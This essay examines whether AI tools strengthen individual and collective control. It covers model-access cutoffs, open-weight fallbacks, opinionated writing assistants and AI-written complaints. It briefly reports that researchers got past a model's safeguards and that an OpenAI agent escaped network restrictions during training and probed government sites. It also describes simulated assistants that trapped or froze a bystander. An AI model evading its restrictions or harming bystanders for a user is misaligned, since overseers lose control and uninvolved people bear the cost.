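In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the Claude capacity it sold to Windsurf, a code editor. Windsurf had less than a week's notice and couldn't find enough capacity elsewhere in time, according to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said the main reason was reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also mentioned a shortage of computing power.

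Windsurf's users lost access to Claude models over a proposed takeover by OpenAI in which they had no say. The purchase fell through, and the start-up Cognition bought Windsurf instead. By 16 July paying users had direct access to a newer Claude model.

Cursor had a longer dispute of the same kind. On 28 August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI said it planned to stop supplying models to the editor on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract let OpenAI cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI doubted that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken them. OpenAI also withheld all future models from Cursor.

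Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (2026). OpenAI was never quite neutral, since it also sells Codex, a competing coding agent. The market research firm IDC argues in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that OpenAI's withdrawal made access to models a competitive weapon.

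Developers could have partly avoided the cutoff by paying OpenAI directly and entering their own access key in Cursor, but the key would not have worked for autocomplete or for agents running in the cloud, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026).

In the end nobody lost access to the existing models. OpenAI extended the deadline on the day it arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement that also brought its most capable model, Astra, to the editor, by then renamed Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections around the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs. The companies have revealed almost nothing about those protections, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, so developers depend on a contract they can't read.

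Neither editor is a tool for public deliberation, but an AI company's rival could buy the firm that makes a city council's software.

### Government orders and safety pauses

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order did not give details of the security concern. Resellers had to cut off their own customers. Vercel, which offers many companies' models through one service, wrote in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know if or when Fable 5 would return.

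The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. It lifted the order on 30 June, and access returned the next day with a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the filter blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. When Anthropic blocks a request, it tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8.

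After 7 July, subscribers on most plans had to pay for Fable 5 with usage credits. Anthropic also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could detect attempts to get around the safeguards. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards at launch "a little too trigger-happy" (Fortune, 2026).

These restrictions were meant to protect people, and a model that helps criminals break into a city's computers increases only the criminals' agency. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process, but argues that this order didn't follow one. The effect on users depended on whether their tools could run on another model. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a budget adviser that could switch to Opus 4.8 became somewhat less capable for 19 days, while one that worked only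 with Fable 5 stopped working.

OpenAI's pause in September 2026 shows how a model's owner could withdraw some of its abilities. After an agent got around network restrictions during training, OpenAI said it would pause "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. Inference means running a trained model, and tool use means letting it search, open files or operate other software. If such a pause covered customers, an advisory system could still discuss a budget but couldn't check the accounts. There is no sign that this pause covered them. Boston 25 News' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, an Associated Press report, describes it as a pause in training and mentions no loss of service.

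### A self-hosted agent with a rented model

Users can run an agent on their own computers and still depend on a model they don't control. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent, in late 2025. It runs on the user's computer, stores its memory there in ordinary files, and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Users can read and change its code, but the agent needs a language model to decide what to do, and most users connected it to a commercial one. Its early documentation recommended Claude Opus 4.5, partly because stronger models are better at resisting malicious instructions hidden in emails and web pages.

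Many users paid for Claude through a fixed monthly subscription. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting subscriptions cover outside agents such as OpenClaw, so users had to pay separately for what those agents used. Anthropic's top subscription cost $200 a month, while an agent that reads 5 million tokens and writes 200,000 a day would cost about $900 a month at $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, before any discount for text it reads repeatedly.

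Anthropic had a reasonable case, since an agent that runs all day uses far more computing power than a person typing questions. OpenClaw's users also kept their files, settings and freedom to connect another model. This leaves them better off than customers of a closed assistant, who would lose all three. Still, OpenClaw's users are in a position similar to that of the cryptocurrency owners in Marlinspike's account, who held their own keys but relied on a company's servers to see what they owned.

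### Opinions that come with the model

A model owner's influence is hardest to resist when it changes what users think. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues tested whether a writing assistant could do this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and was secretly set up to favour one side. People with the assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue its side in their posts, and about 1.2 times as likely to hold that opinion in a survey afterwards.

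The effect on the posts could come from laziness, since accepting a suggestion is quicker than writing a sentence. The effect on the survey answers is more important because participants gave those answers without the assistant. That effect was smaller, which suggests that many people used the assistant's suggestions in their posts without coming to believe them.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later ran two more experiments, with a total of 2,582 participants, on political subjects such as the death penalty. People's attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most didn't notice that it was biased. Suggestions that appeared while people wrote influenced them more than similar arguments shown as plain text. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

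These studies measured attitudes soon after a single writing task, so they can't show whether the change lasts. They also used deliberately one-sided assistants, so they show what a model's owner could do but not whether any owner does it. For a council, the direction of the effect matters more than its size. If nine members use assistants with different leanings, the influences partly cancel out, but if all nine use the same model, they all move the same way, as do the residents who use it to write to them.

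A model's owner can quickly change how it responds to users. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions on X. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the instructions that Grok received with every question. Users noticed within hours because the replies were absurd. A subtler bias, such as a slight preference for lower taxes, would have been much harder to notice.

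### Open-weight models as the fallback

An open-weight model's trained parameters are published, so others can run and alter it. A city that has downloaded one can keep the version it tested, decide what to log and which requests the model should refuse, and nobody else can retire its copy. The city can also try to change the opinions the model expresses. DeepSeek's R1, for example, avoided subjects that the Chinese government censors, and in February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a retrained version that answered questions about them. Others can alter a model to remove safeguards or add propaganda, so a city still has to know who altered the copy it uses.

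The main drawback of open-weight models is that they are weaker than the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put the lag at about four months in May 2026. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, an open-weight model can handle tasks roughly half as long as the leading model can. This is only an illustration, because Epoch's lag and the doubling time come from different measures. If the trend continued, a constant lag in months would also mean a growing gap in task length, from one and a half hours versus three today to 80 hours versus 160.

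A four-month lag hardly matters for many empowerment tools. A model that could summarize a budget well in June can still do so in October, and Forethought thinks developers could build several useful tools on existing models.

Cost is a bigger obstacle for a single city. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they take up about 500 gigabytes, and the text being processed needs additional memory. A machine with eight high-end AI chips can hold both. Running it all year would cost about $210,000, assuming a rent of $3 per chip per hour. OpenAI charges $2 per million tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol to read text, so the same money would pay for it to read a 400-page budget of 200,000 tokens more than 500,000 times.

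Few cities need a server all year, though. Renting one for 100 hours would cost $2,400, and fifty cities could share one year-round for about $4,200 each. A city can also pay a company to host the model. Several companies can host the same open-weight model, so the city can switch hosts and keep using the model it has tested, which it can't do with a model that only one company controls.

Users can keep a downloaded model permanently, but they depend on companies for new ones, and those companies can stop publishing them when it no longer serves their interests. Politics can also affect which models companies use. Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. It has since told two committees of the US House of Representatives that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models, according to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*.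 In their report, the committees find that the United States has no open model that competes with the Chinese ones on price and performance, and they recommend a national programme to develop one and a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and contracts.

Switzerland has already built a model with public money. In September 2025 two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, in versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data, so outsiders can investigate where a bias comes from instead of only detecting it in the answers. At half a byte per parameter, the larger version fits in 35 gigabytes, on a single high-end chip. But Apertus was well behind the leading commercial models at release, and a public model needs new funding every time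 it has to catch up. A government that funds a model also has an interest in how the model describes that government, which is why publishing the data and code matters.

### When is it enough to be able to leave?

People can depend on a supplier without being under its control. A city depends on shops for paper, but no shop can decide what the city prints, because another shop sells the same paper. AI suppliers also compete, so a tool that can use several models gives its users some of the same protection. For example, OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, so most Cursor users would hardly have noticed the cutoff.

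The less it costs users to switch models, the less a supplier can impose on them. Suppose the city pays $30,000 a year, a rival offers an equally good model at the same price, and testing it and moving would cost $5,000. If the supplier raises its price by $10,000 a year, the city would recover the cost of switching in six months. If switching costs $60,000 because the city has customized its model, recovering that cost would take six years, and the city will probably pay the higher price. Developers can keep switching costs down by storing records outside the supplier's system and keeping a set of questions for testing new models. They can also run two models side by side and show members where the answers differ, which may reveal a default opinion that members would miss if they saw only one model's answers.

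Switching also takes time, and suppliers don't always give enough.

| Case | Who caused the change | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and o3 retirement | OpenAI | Six months |
| Cursor | OpenAI | 76 days |
| Windsurf | Anthropic | Less than a week |
| Fable 5 | US government | None |

A city that takes three months to approve a new supplier would have been ready for only the first of these four, but it would have been ready for all of them if it had approved two suppliers in advance.

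Competition protects users less when all suppliers have the same incentives. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher ratings to conversations that risked disempowering them. If users everywhere prefer an assistant that agrees with them, every supplier has a reason to sell one, and users who switch suppliers just get another assistant that flatters them. Suppliers may also all prefer to sell agents rather than advisers, if agents are more profitable.

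A government can restrict several suppliers at once. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 1% chance of being unavailable in the week of the budget vote. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. If half of each supplier's risk comes from orders that affect both, the chance rises to about 1 in 200. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American companies, so a city that uses all three could still lose them to one government's order. An open-weight model on the city's own server would protect it better, unless the order also covered that model.

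The ability to switch suppliers also helps less when a user needs the best model because an opponent has it. If a bus company negotiates with the newest model and the city uses one that handles tasks half as long, the city may get a worse contract even though its tool works as well as before. The city can switch only to a supplier that is at least as good, and sometimes there isn't one. OpenAI's August decision would have left Cursor with the older OpenAI models until November but denied it Astra from the start.

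## Do empowered individuals add up to collective control?

Better tools for individuals increase collective control only under certain conditions. Collective control is a population's power to set and change the course of its institutions, so it depends on how people's efforts combine as well as on how capable each person is. Those efforts can cancel out, overwhelm the officials who are supposed to respond, or leave other people worse off. The best evidence so far comes from courts and online job markets, where AI has made complaints and applications much easier to write.

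### Why a group can be weaker than its members

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people who share an interest often fail to act on it, because each benefits from success whether or not they helped. Suppose a landlord won't repair the heating in a building with 200 tenants, and the repair would be worth $500 to each. A tenant who spends an evening campaigning for it raises the chance of success by one percentage point. Her evening is worth $1,000 to all the tenants together (1% × 200 × $500) but only $5 to her. If every tenant values an evening at $100, they all stay home. The landlord doesn't have this problem, because he keeps everything he saves by not repairing the heating.

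AI can help by reducing the time it takes to participate, but the reduction has to be large. If a person's help would bring her a $5 benefit, and an assistant cuts the work to $10 worth of her time, she still loses $5 by helping. She would join in if the work took only $4 worth of her time. Olson thought that large groups usually needed compulsion or members-only benefits, such as a union's insurance, to get people to contribute.

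People who do take part may still be unable to decide together. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit ask when a group can hold views and goals of its own and act on them consistently. They show that majority voting doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the nine council members agree that the city should keep the library only if it can afford to and enough residents use it.

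| Members | Can the city afford it? | Do enough residents use it? | Keep the library? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three members | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three others | Yes | No | No |
| The remaining three | No | Yes | No |
| Council majority | Yes, 6–3 | Yes, 6–3 | No, 6–3 |

Each member is consistent, yet the council accepts both reasons for keeping the library and then votes to close it. Giving the nine members better assistants wouldn't help, because no member has made a mistake. The council needs a shared procedure, such as voting on each reason and accepting the conclusion that follows from those votes, even though six members would then have to accept a decision they oppose. A deliberation tool could at least point out the contradiction before the final vote.

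### When both sides get the same tool

In a contest, one side's progress can cancel out the other's. A simple model from economics makes each side's chance of winning equal to its share of the total effort:

P(tenants win) = T / (T + L)

T is the tenants' effort and L is the landlord's.

| | Tenants | Landlord | Tenants' chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| AI multiplies both efforts by 10 | 100 | 900 | 10% |
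| AI multiplies the tenants' by 10 and the landlord's by 20 | 100 | 1,800 | 5.3% |
| AI adds 100 to each | 110 | 190 | 37% |

If AI multiplies both sides' efforts by ten, the tenants can research the law and write letters ten times as effectively and still have a 10% chance. If the landlord gains more from AI than the tenants do, their chance falls even though they have become far more capable.

The last row gives some reason for hope, because AI may work more like a free lawyer who does the same fixed amount of work for each side. This seems plausible for a routine letter, which an assistant can write about as well as a law firm. In a long case, the side with more staff to direct the AI and more money for computing will probably get more from it. The model also assumes that only effort affects the outcome. If the court cares who is right, tenants with a good claim benefit from stating it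 clearly, even when AI improves the landlord's arguments too.

Something similar has happened to freelance programmers. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com between 2021 and 2024. The average job attracted 29 applications before the release of ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. Employers filled almost the same share of jobs, so each application's chance of success fell by 55%. AI may not explain the whole increase, but making it easier to apply did not create more jobs.

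### Institutions under a flood

Text that takes little effort to write can also overwhelm the people who have to read it. Peters reports in *Drowning in AI tide* that an AI-driven campaign generated at least 1,588 objections to a single planning application in Manchester. If a planning office had 25 hours to read objections, it could spend 15 minutes on each of 100 letters, but less than a minute on each of 1,588.

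One person can take up most of that time. Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system* describes a housing application in the English Midlands that drew more than 500 emails from one resident, all apparently written by AI. They included an error-filled 160-page report on the developer's 35-page transport statement.

Complaints bodies have also become busier. The European Ombudsman (2026), which handles complaints about EU institutions, received 54% more in 2025 than in 2024, and believes this is partly because AI tools suggest it to people looking for help. FSCL, which resolves financial disputes in New Zealand, investigated 49% more in 2025/26 and names AI as one cause, alongside financial hardship. Australia's equivalent body received 23% more complaints in early 2026 than a year before, according to Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia’s financial complaints system*.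 Peters reports smaller increases of 6% and 7% in information requests to two English councils. Rosenbaum, in *Generative complaints*, found a recent rise in cases at Britain's main complaints services but notes little direct evidence of AI's role.

The most detailed figures come from American federal courts. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that people without a lawyer brought 16.8% of non-prisoner civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year, up from a long-run average of 11%. The growth was in types of case that rely on formulaic documents. *The New Pro Se*, Or Cohen-Sasson's study of about 2.8 million filings, found a similar rise. The number of these cases rose from about 23,000 a year between 2005 and 2022 to 41,490 in 2025, according to Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*.

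Shah and Levy also ran 1,600 complaints through an AI-text detector, which flagged 0.1% of those from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those from early 2026. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 that this proves only that people draft with AI, and that growing consumer debt may have brought more people to court. The concentration in simple cases doesn't rule out debt as a cause, since a debt crisis would also produce many simple lawsuits.

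These plaintiffs' chances have hardly changed. Courts dismissed about 60% of their cases before AI and have dismissed 63% since, and fewer than 1% of plaintiffs won in either period. But about 20% of cases ended in a settlement before AI, and 23% have since. If those rates apply to the number of lawsuits filed, settlements rose from about 4,600 a year to about 9,500. Thousands more people a year may be getting something from their lawsuits, even though the average case goes no better. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* also describes the paper as hinting that AI helps people get to court, although Shah and Levy don't draw that conclusion.

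Some of the burden falls on other people, such as employers, who have to answer more lawsuits. Lawsuits brought against them without a lawyer rose by 49% in 2025, according to a law firm quoted in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026). Cohen-Sasson found that courts dismissed 61.1% of complaints with signs of AI-written text, compared with 53.6% of the rest. He thinks the work of drafting used to discourage weak cases and lawyers warned people about them, whereas chatbots tend to agree with their users. People with weak cases may also be more likely to use AI because no lawyer will take them on.

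Institutions can respond with AI of their own. MHCLG Digital's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026) describes a trial in which planners near Cambridge used a tool that summarized three consultations in 16 minutes. The same job had taken 18.5 hours by hand. At that speed, an office could keep up with almost any number of letters. But 1,588 letters would then reach the planner as a few paragraphs, and the design of the summary would determine which objections she sees.

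Some councils are considering word limits, or asking residents to explain their concerns aloud. PAS, which advises English councils on planning, is trying to improve the letters. It wrote *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* partly for AI systems to read, so that chatbots direct residents to the relevant parts of the local plan.

### When a good letter stops meaning anything

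Effort can convey information about a person, and that information can be lost when AI removes the effort. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 that an employer can learn from a signal if it is easier for able workers to send than for others. For example, a programmer who understands a job can quickly describe how she would do it, while one who doesn't would need much longer and so sends a general message. The employer can then tell them apart before seeing their work.

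Galdin and Silbert had a language model grade how well applications on Freelancer.com were tailored to the job. Before ChatGPT, on jobs with bids between $30 and $250, raising that grade by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering her price by $26. Afterwards, employers would pay far less for a tailored application, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

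They then simulated a market in which written applications reveal nothing. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5% on average, and workers' total benefit from the market fell by 4%, even though they no longer spent any time writing. These are a model's estimates of an extreme case, since real employers can still ask for a sample of work, but they show how a tool can help each worker who uses it and still leave workers as a group worse off.

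Councils rely on similar signals. A resident who spends an evening writing four pages about the library shows councillors that she cares. If AI can produce the same letter in seconds, they may discount all such letters, including hers. One objector described by Longwall accidentally sent a council his whole conversation with ChatGPT. When he asked ChatGPT whether it could add anything, it suggested flood risk, heritage and several other grounds for objecting. An official who saw only the finished letter couldn't have known which of these mattered to him.

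However, the effort people put into writing to their council was never a fair measure of public opinion. A retired resident has more free evenings than a parent with two jobs. If letters become so easy to write that a council surveys a random sample of residents instead, it may get a better picture of what residents want.

### Better agents get better deals

Equal access to AI doesn't ensure equal representation if some people have better models. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which AI agents traded personal belongings on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents with $100 each then bargained with one another without anyone approving individual deals. They agreed on 186 trades worth just over $4,000, including one that left an employee with a snowboard identical to the one he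 already owned.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, it secretly gave each participant an even chance of having a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. People with Opus made about two more deals. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the average price was about $20. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

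The participants hardly noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference, so people couldn't make up for a weaker model with tougher instructions.

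The stakes were small, and volunteers from an AI company may have been easier to please than other people. The price differences are still worrying, because every extra dollar for a seller comes from a buyer. If the landlord has the best model and the tenants use free ones, AI could widen the gap between them while both sides think the result is fair. The 200 tenants could do better by each putting in $5 a month and spending the combined $1,000 on one very good agent.

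### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant can also harm people who have nothing to do with the deal. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) calls this bystander disempowerment. One example is a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, which makes it harder for her colleagues to organize their own work.

Yang and colleagues measure the loss with a version of the empowerment formula that uses what people normally do instead of the best they could do. For example, if a neighbour's assistant reserves most evenings in a community room as soon as booking opens, a tenants' group has fewer evenings to choose from and loses empowerment.

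Yang and colleagues tested the idea in simulations on a five-by-five grid. A user and a bystander walked towards their own goals while an assistant moved boxes that could block their way. Some assistants were trained to increase the user's empowerment, and others to work out the user's goal and help reach it. Neither kind took the bystander into account. The bystander counted as disempowered if she had less influence than she would have had with an assistant that acted at random.

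| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost influence: assistant trained for the user's empowerment | Bystander lost influence: assistant trained for the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% of layouts | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants blocked the bystander's path, and one left her trapped in a corner because freeing her didn't help the user. The largest difference between assistants trained for the user's goal and those trained for the user's empowerment appeared when they could freeze her. Yang and colleagues think the first group treated her movements as interference, while the second already modeled her as moving at random and so had less reason to stop her.

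Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to increase the combined empowerment of the user and the bystander. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where she had lost influence and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. No people took part in these simulations. The simulated bystander couldn't complain or change her approach, while real neighbours can do both if they know that an assistant took the room.

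### Skill without leverage

To influence an institution, even a perfectly organized group needs something the institution wants. Institutions have listened to people partly because they depended on people's work and taxes, and better tools can't restore that dependence once AI removes it.

Suppose a city has 100 bus drivers, and each one who strikes costs the bus company $1,000 a day. If half of them strike, the company loses $50,000 a day. An AI organizing tool that persuades all 100 to join doubles the loss to $100,000. Now suppose driverless buses cover most routes, so each striking driver costs the company only $100 a day. Even if the tool persuades every driver to strike, the company loses only $10,000 a day, so the drivers have much less power than when half of them went on strike before the driverless buses.

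The drivers' example is a strong reason to doubt that better coordination can preserve workers' bargaining power, but a weaker reason to expect people to lose their voting power and legal rights too. Residents who don't work can still vote a council out, and a lease still protects a tenant who has lost their job. Better tools can help people use these rights as long as courts and officials enforce them.

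### Tools for groups

The hopeful view is that groups have more to gain from software than individuals do. Nielsen (2008), in *Why Augmenting Collective Intelligence is Easier than Augmenting Individual Intelligence*, points out that people who work together have to put their thoughts into words or other symbols. Software can search and combine thoughts expressed this way, but not those that stay in someone's head. His examples include Google, Linux and Wikipedia.

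Nielsen also observed that progress on tools for individual thinking had been slow, but chatbots have changed that. His examples are also easier cases than politics, because one person's contribution to Wikipedia seldom cancels another's, and programmers who dislike a version of Linux can make their own. A city council, by contrast, has to choose one budget for everybody. His argument therefore works better for shared knowledge than for shared decisions.

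In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier extends the hope to decisions. He leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's idea that people could settle many conflicts privately if bargaining were cheap and easy. AI agents informed of their users' preferences could make it so. In one of his examples, the agents of 10,000 residents instantly form a coalition and name a price for accepting a factory's emissions.

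Suppose a factory would gain $300,000 from emissions that would do $50 of harm to each of 10,000 residents, or $500,000 in total. If organizing costs each resident $60 in time, nobody does it and the factory pollutes. If an AI agent can do it for $1 each, the residents demand at least $500,000 to accept the emissions, and the factory is better off not polluting.

This works only if the residents have a right to clean air. If the factory has a right to pollute, the residents must pay it at least $300,000, or $30 each, to stop. Anyone who refuses to pay still gets the clean air, so Olson's problem returns. Krier acknowledges that bargains depend on who starts with which rights, and that a poor farmer may sell his rights cheaply because he needs cash. Krier leaves the choice of rights to law and democratic politics. He also concedes that nobody can force a government to keep a promise, but hopes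 automated auditing will make broken promises easier to detect.

Group bargaining also gives people a reason to hold out for more. When a developer needs every homeowner's agreement, Krier suggests that each owner privately state the lowest payment they would accept and that all receive the same price. He argues that nobody gains by exaggerating, because that only risks losing the deal. But if the price has to satisfy everyone, the owner who states the highest figure sets it. If she would accept $1,000 but guesses that the developer can pay $2,000 per home, she can ask for $1,800 and will probably get it. Krier's other safeguards, such as taxing people on the price they claim, address this problem more directly.

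Krier wants governments to give poorer people credits for AI agents, and notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Project Deal suggests this may not be true of agents. An instant coalition also raises the question of whose control it represents. If the 10,000 residents learn the price only after their agents have agreed to it, they have delegated the decision, even if they like the result.

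Assurance contracts are a simpler way to act together, and they leave the decision with people. Like the joint purchase by fifty cities, such a contract takes effect only once enough people have signed. The tenants could use one to withhold their rent over the heating, where the law allows it. The strike would start only when, say, 180 of the 200 had signed, so nobody would have to take the risk alone.

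The threshold matters a great deal. If each tenant independently has a 95% chance of signing, all 200 will sign about once in 28,500 attempts, but at least 180 will sign 99.9% of the time. But a threshold below 200 lets some tenants benefit without taking part. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy, the dominant assurance contract. If too few people sign, the organizer pays a small bonus to those who did, so even a tenant who expects the plan to fail has a reason to sign.

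AI could explain the contract to each tenant in her own language and answer her questions. But crowdfunding sites used the same principle long before chatbots, so a lack of software is probably not the main reason tenants seldom organize this way.

### Quick protests and lasting organizations

Making it easier to organize can also leave a movement weaker. In *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci distinguishes the size of a protest from the lasting capacity of the movement behind it. The organizers of the 1963 March on Washington spent months arranging it and drew on years of experience working together. In 2013, social media helped the Gezi Park protests in Istanbul become enormous within days. But the protesters had no agreed way to make decisions, so they found it hard to negotiate or change tactics once the government responded, a problem Tufekci calls a tactical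 freeze. She also argues that those in power learn less from a large crowd when it takes little work to assemble one.

AI could make this problem worse by doing the work through which members learn to trust one another. If the tenants' assistants write every letter and arrange a rent strike overnight, the tenants may not know who can speak for them when the landlord offers to repair half the radiators. But many volunteer groups fail because nobody wants to keep the minutes and collect the fees, so AI could also help the association last by doing those chores. The effect will depend on which tasks the tenants hand over. They lose little if software takes the minutes, but they need practice in settling disagreements themselves.

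### When individual gains become control

For the tenants, better assistants would turn into control over how the landlord runs the building under five conditions:

- **They gain at least as much from AI as the landlord does.** A shared adviser is more likely to achieve this than 200 free chatbots.
- **Someone has to answer them.** A housing court must rule on their claim, whereas a council that merely consults them can ignore what they write.
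- **They can reach a decision and change it.** An elected committee can accept the half-repaired heating or refuse it, and the tenants can replace the committee if they disagree.
- **They have something the landlord can't easily do without or take away.** Rent serves this purpose only if he can't quickly evict them and find new tenants.
- **Other people can object.** If the landlord pays for the heating by raising rents in his next building, the tenants there need a way to be heard.

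AI can help directly with the first condition and with parts of the second and third. The fourth depends mainly on housing law and the local supply of homes. A tenants' association with secure leases and an elected committee already has much of what it needs, and a good adviser would make it stronger. Without secure leases, the same adviser could help the tenants write an excellent letter, but the landlord could respond by ending their tenancies.

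## Are better tools the wrong kind of answer?

Better tools are the wrong answer when people already know what they want but can't make anyone act on it. A tenant whose landlord can end the lease at will needs a different law more than a better assistant. Critics call it solutionism to treat a political problem like this as a technical one. The history of software for democracy supports much of their case, and so does its best-known success, an online consultation process in Taiwan. The critics are less convincing about technologies that make new political arrangements possible, such as satellites used to check whether a country is keeping a treaty.

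### The case against technical fixes

The writer Evgeny Morozov popularized the term in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013). He argues that technologists turn complicated social questions into neat problems that software can solve, often without asking whether there was a problem. He also thinks some of the inefficiency in politics is worth keeping. Suppose the nine council members argue about the library for three hours. A developer may see a slow meeting and offer software that finds a compromise in ten minutes. But the members may disagree about what the city owes its poorest residents, and a long public argument gives those residents time to turn up and object.

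*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), by Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues, warns computer scientists of a "solutionism trap", the failure to see that the best solution may not involve technology. The risk is high where people still disagree about what they want, because a program needs one definition of the goal. Software that ranks budgets by fairness has to assume either that every district should get the same money per resident or that poorer districts should get more, a choice that is the council's job to make.

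Technology can also shift power without anyone intending it. "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980), by the political theorist Langdon Winner, describes a tomato harvester developed at the University of California. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and about 32,000 jobs had disappeared by the late 1970s. Winner doesn't think anyone plotted this. AI agents that work best for clients with big budgets and expert staff could concentrate influence in the same way.

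The computer scientist Kentaro Toyama, who co-founded Microsoft's research lab in India, makes the most easily tested claim. In *Geek Heresy* (2015) he recalls that his educational technology worked in pilot schools with committed teachers and failed elsewhere. He concludes that technology amplifies the intent and capacity people already have. For example, software that doubles the number of residents' requests a city hall can answer would take a well-run city hall from 100 a week to 200 and a badly run one from 20 to 40, widening the gap from 80 to 160. It would make no difference in a city hall that doesn't intend to answer anyone.

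AI can narrow gaps in capacity. *Generative AI at Work*, a study of about 5,000 customer-support workers by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, found that an AI assistant raised novices' output by about a third and barely helped the most experienced workers. But all of these workers were already trying to help customers, because their employer paid them to. The study counts against Toyama's view of capacity but doesn't test his point about intent.

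### Critics of AI for deliberation

In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) apply Morozov's argument to citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected people discuss an issue and make recommendations. They observed a 2023 European Union panel on virtual worlds, whose organizers gave participants goggles to meet as avatars. The goggles added nothing to the discussion and made it harder for older people to take part, and the session ended up almost entirely on video calls. The panel's recommendations were very friendly to business. They argue that focusing on the format distracts from the bigger question of whether such panels can challenge anyone powerful.

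Oleart and Palomo Hernández also criticize the Habermas Machine, the Google DeepMind system that drafts statements a group might accept. Participants never argue with one another, so they don't change their minds because of what another person said. Oleart and Palomo Hernández call this deliberation without citizens. They overstate the case when they write that participants only rank statements, since participants also write their own opinions and criticize the drafts. But participants still don't have to answer one another's objections.

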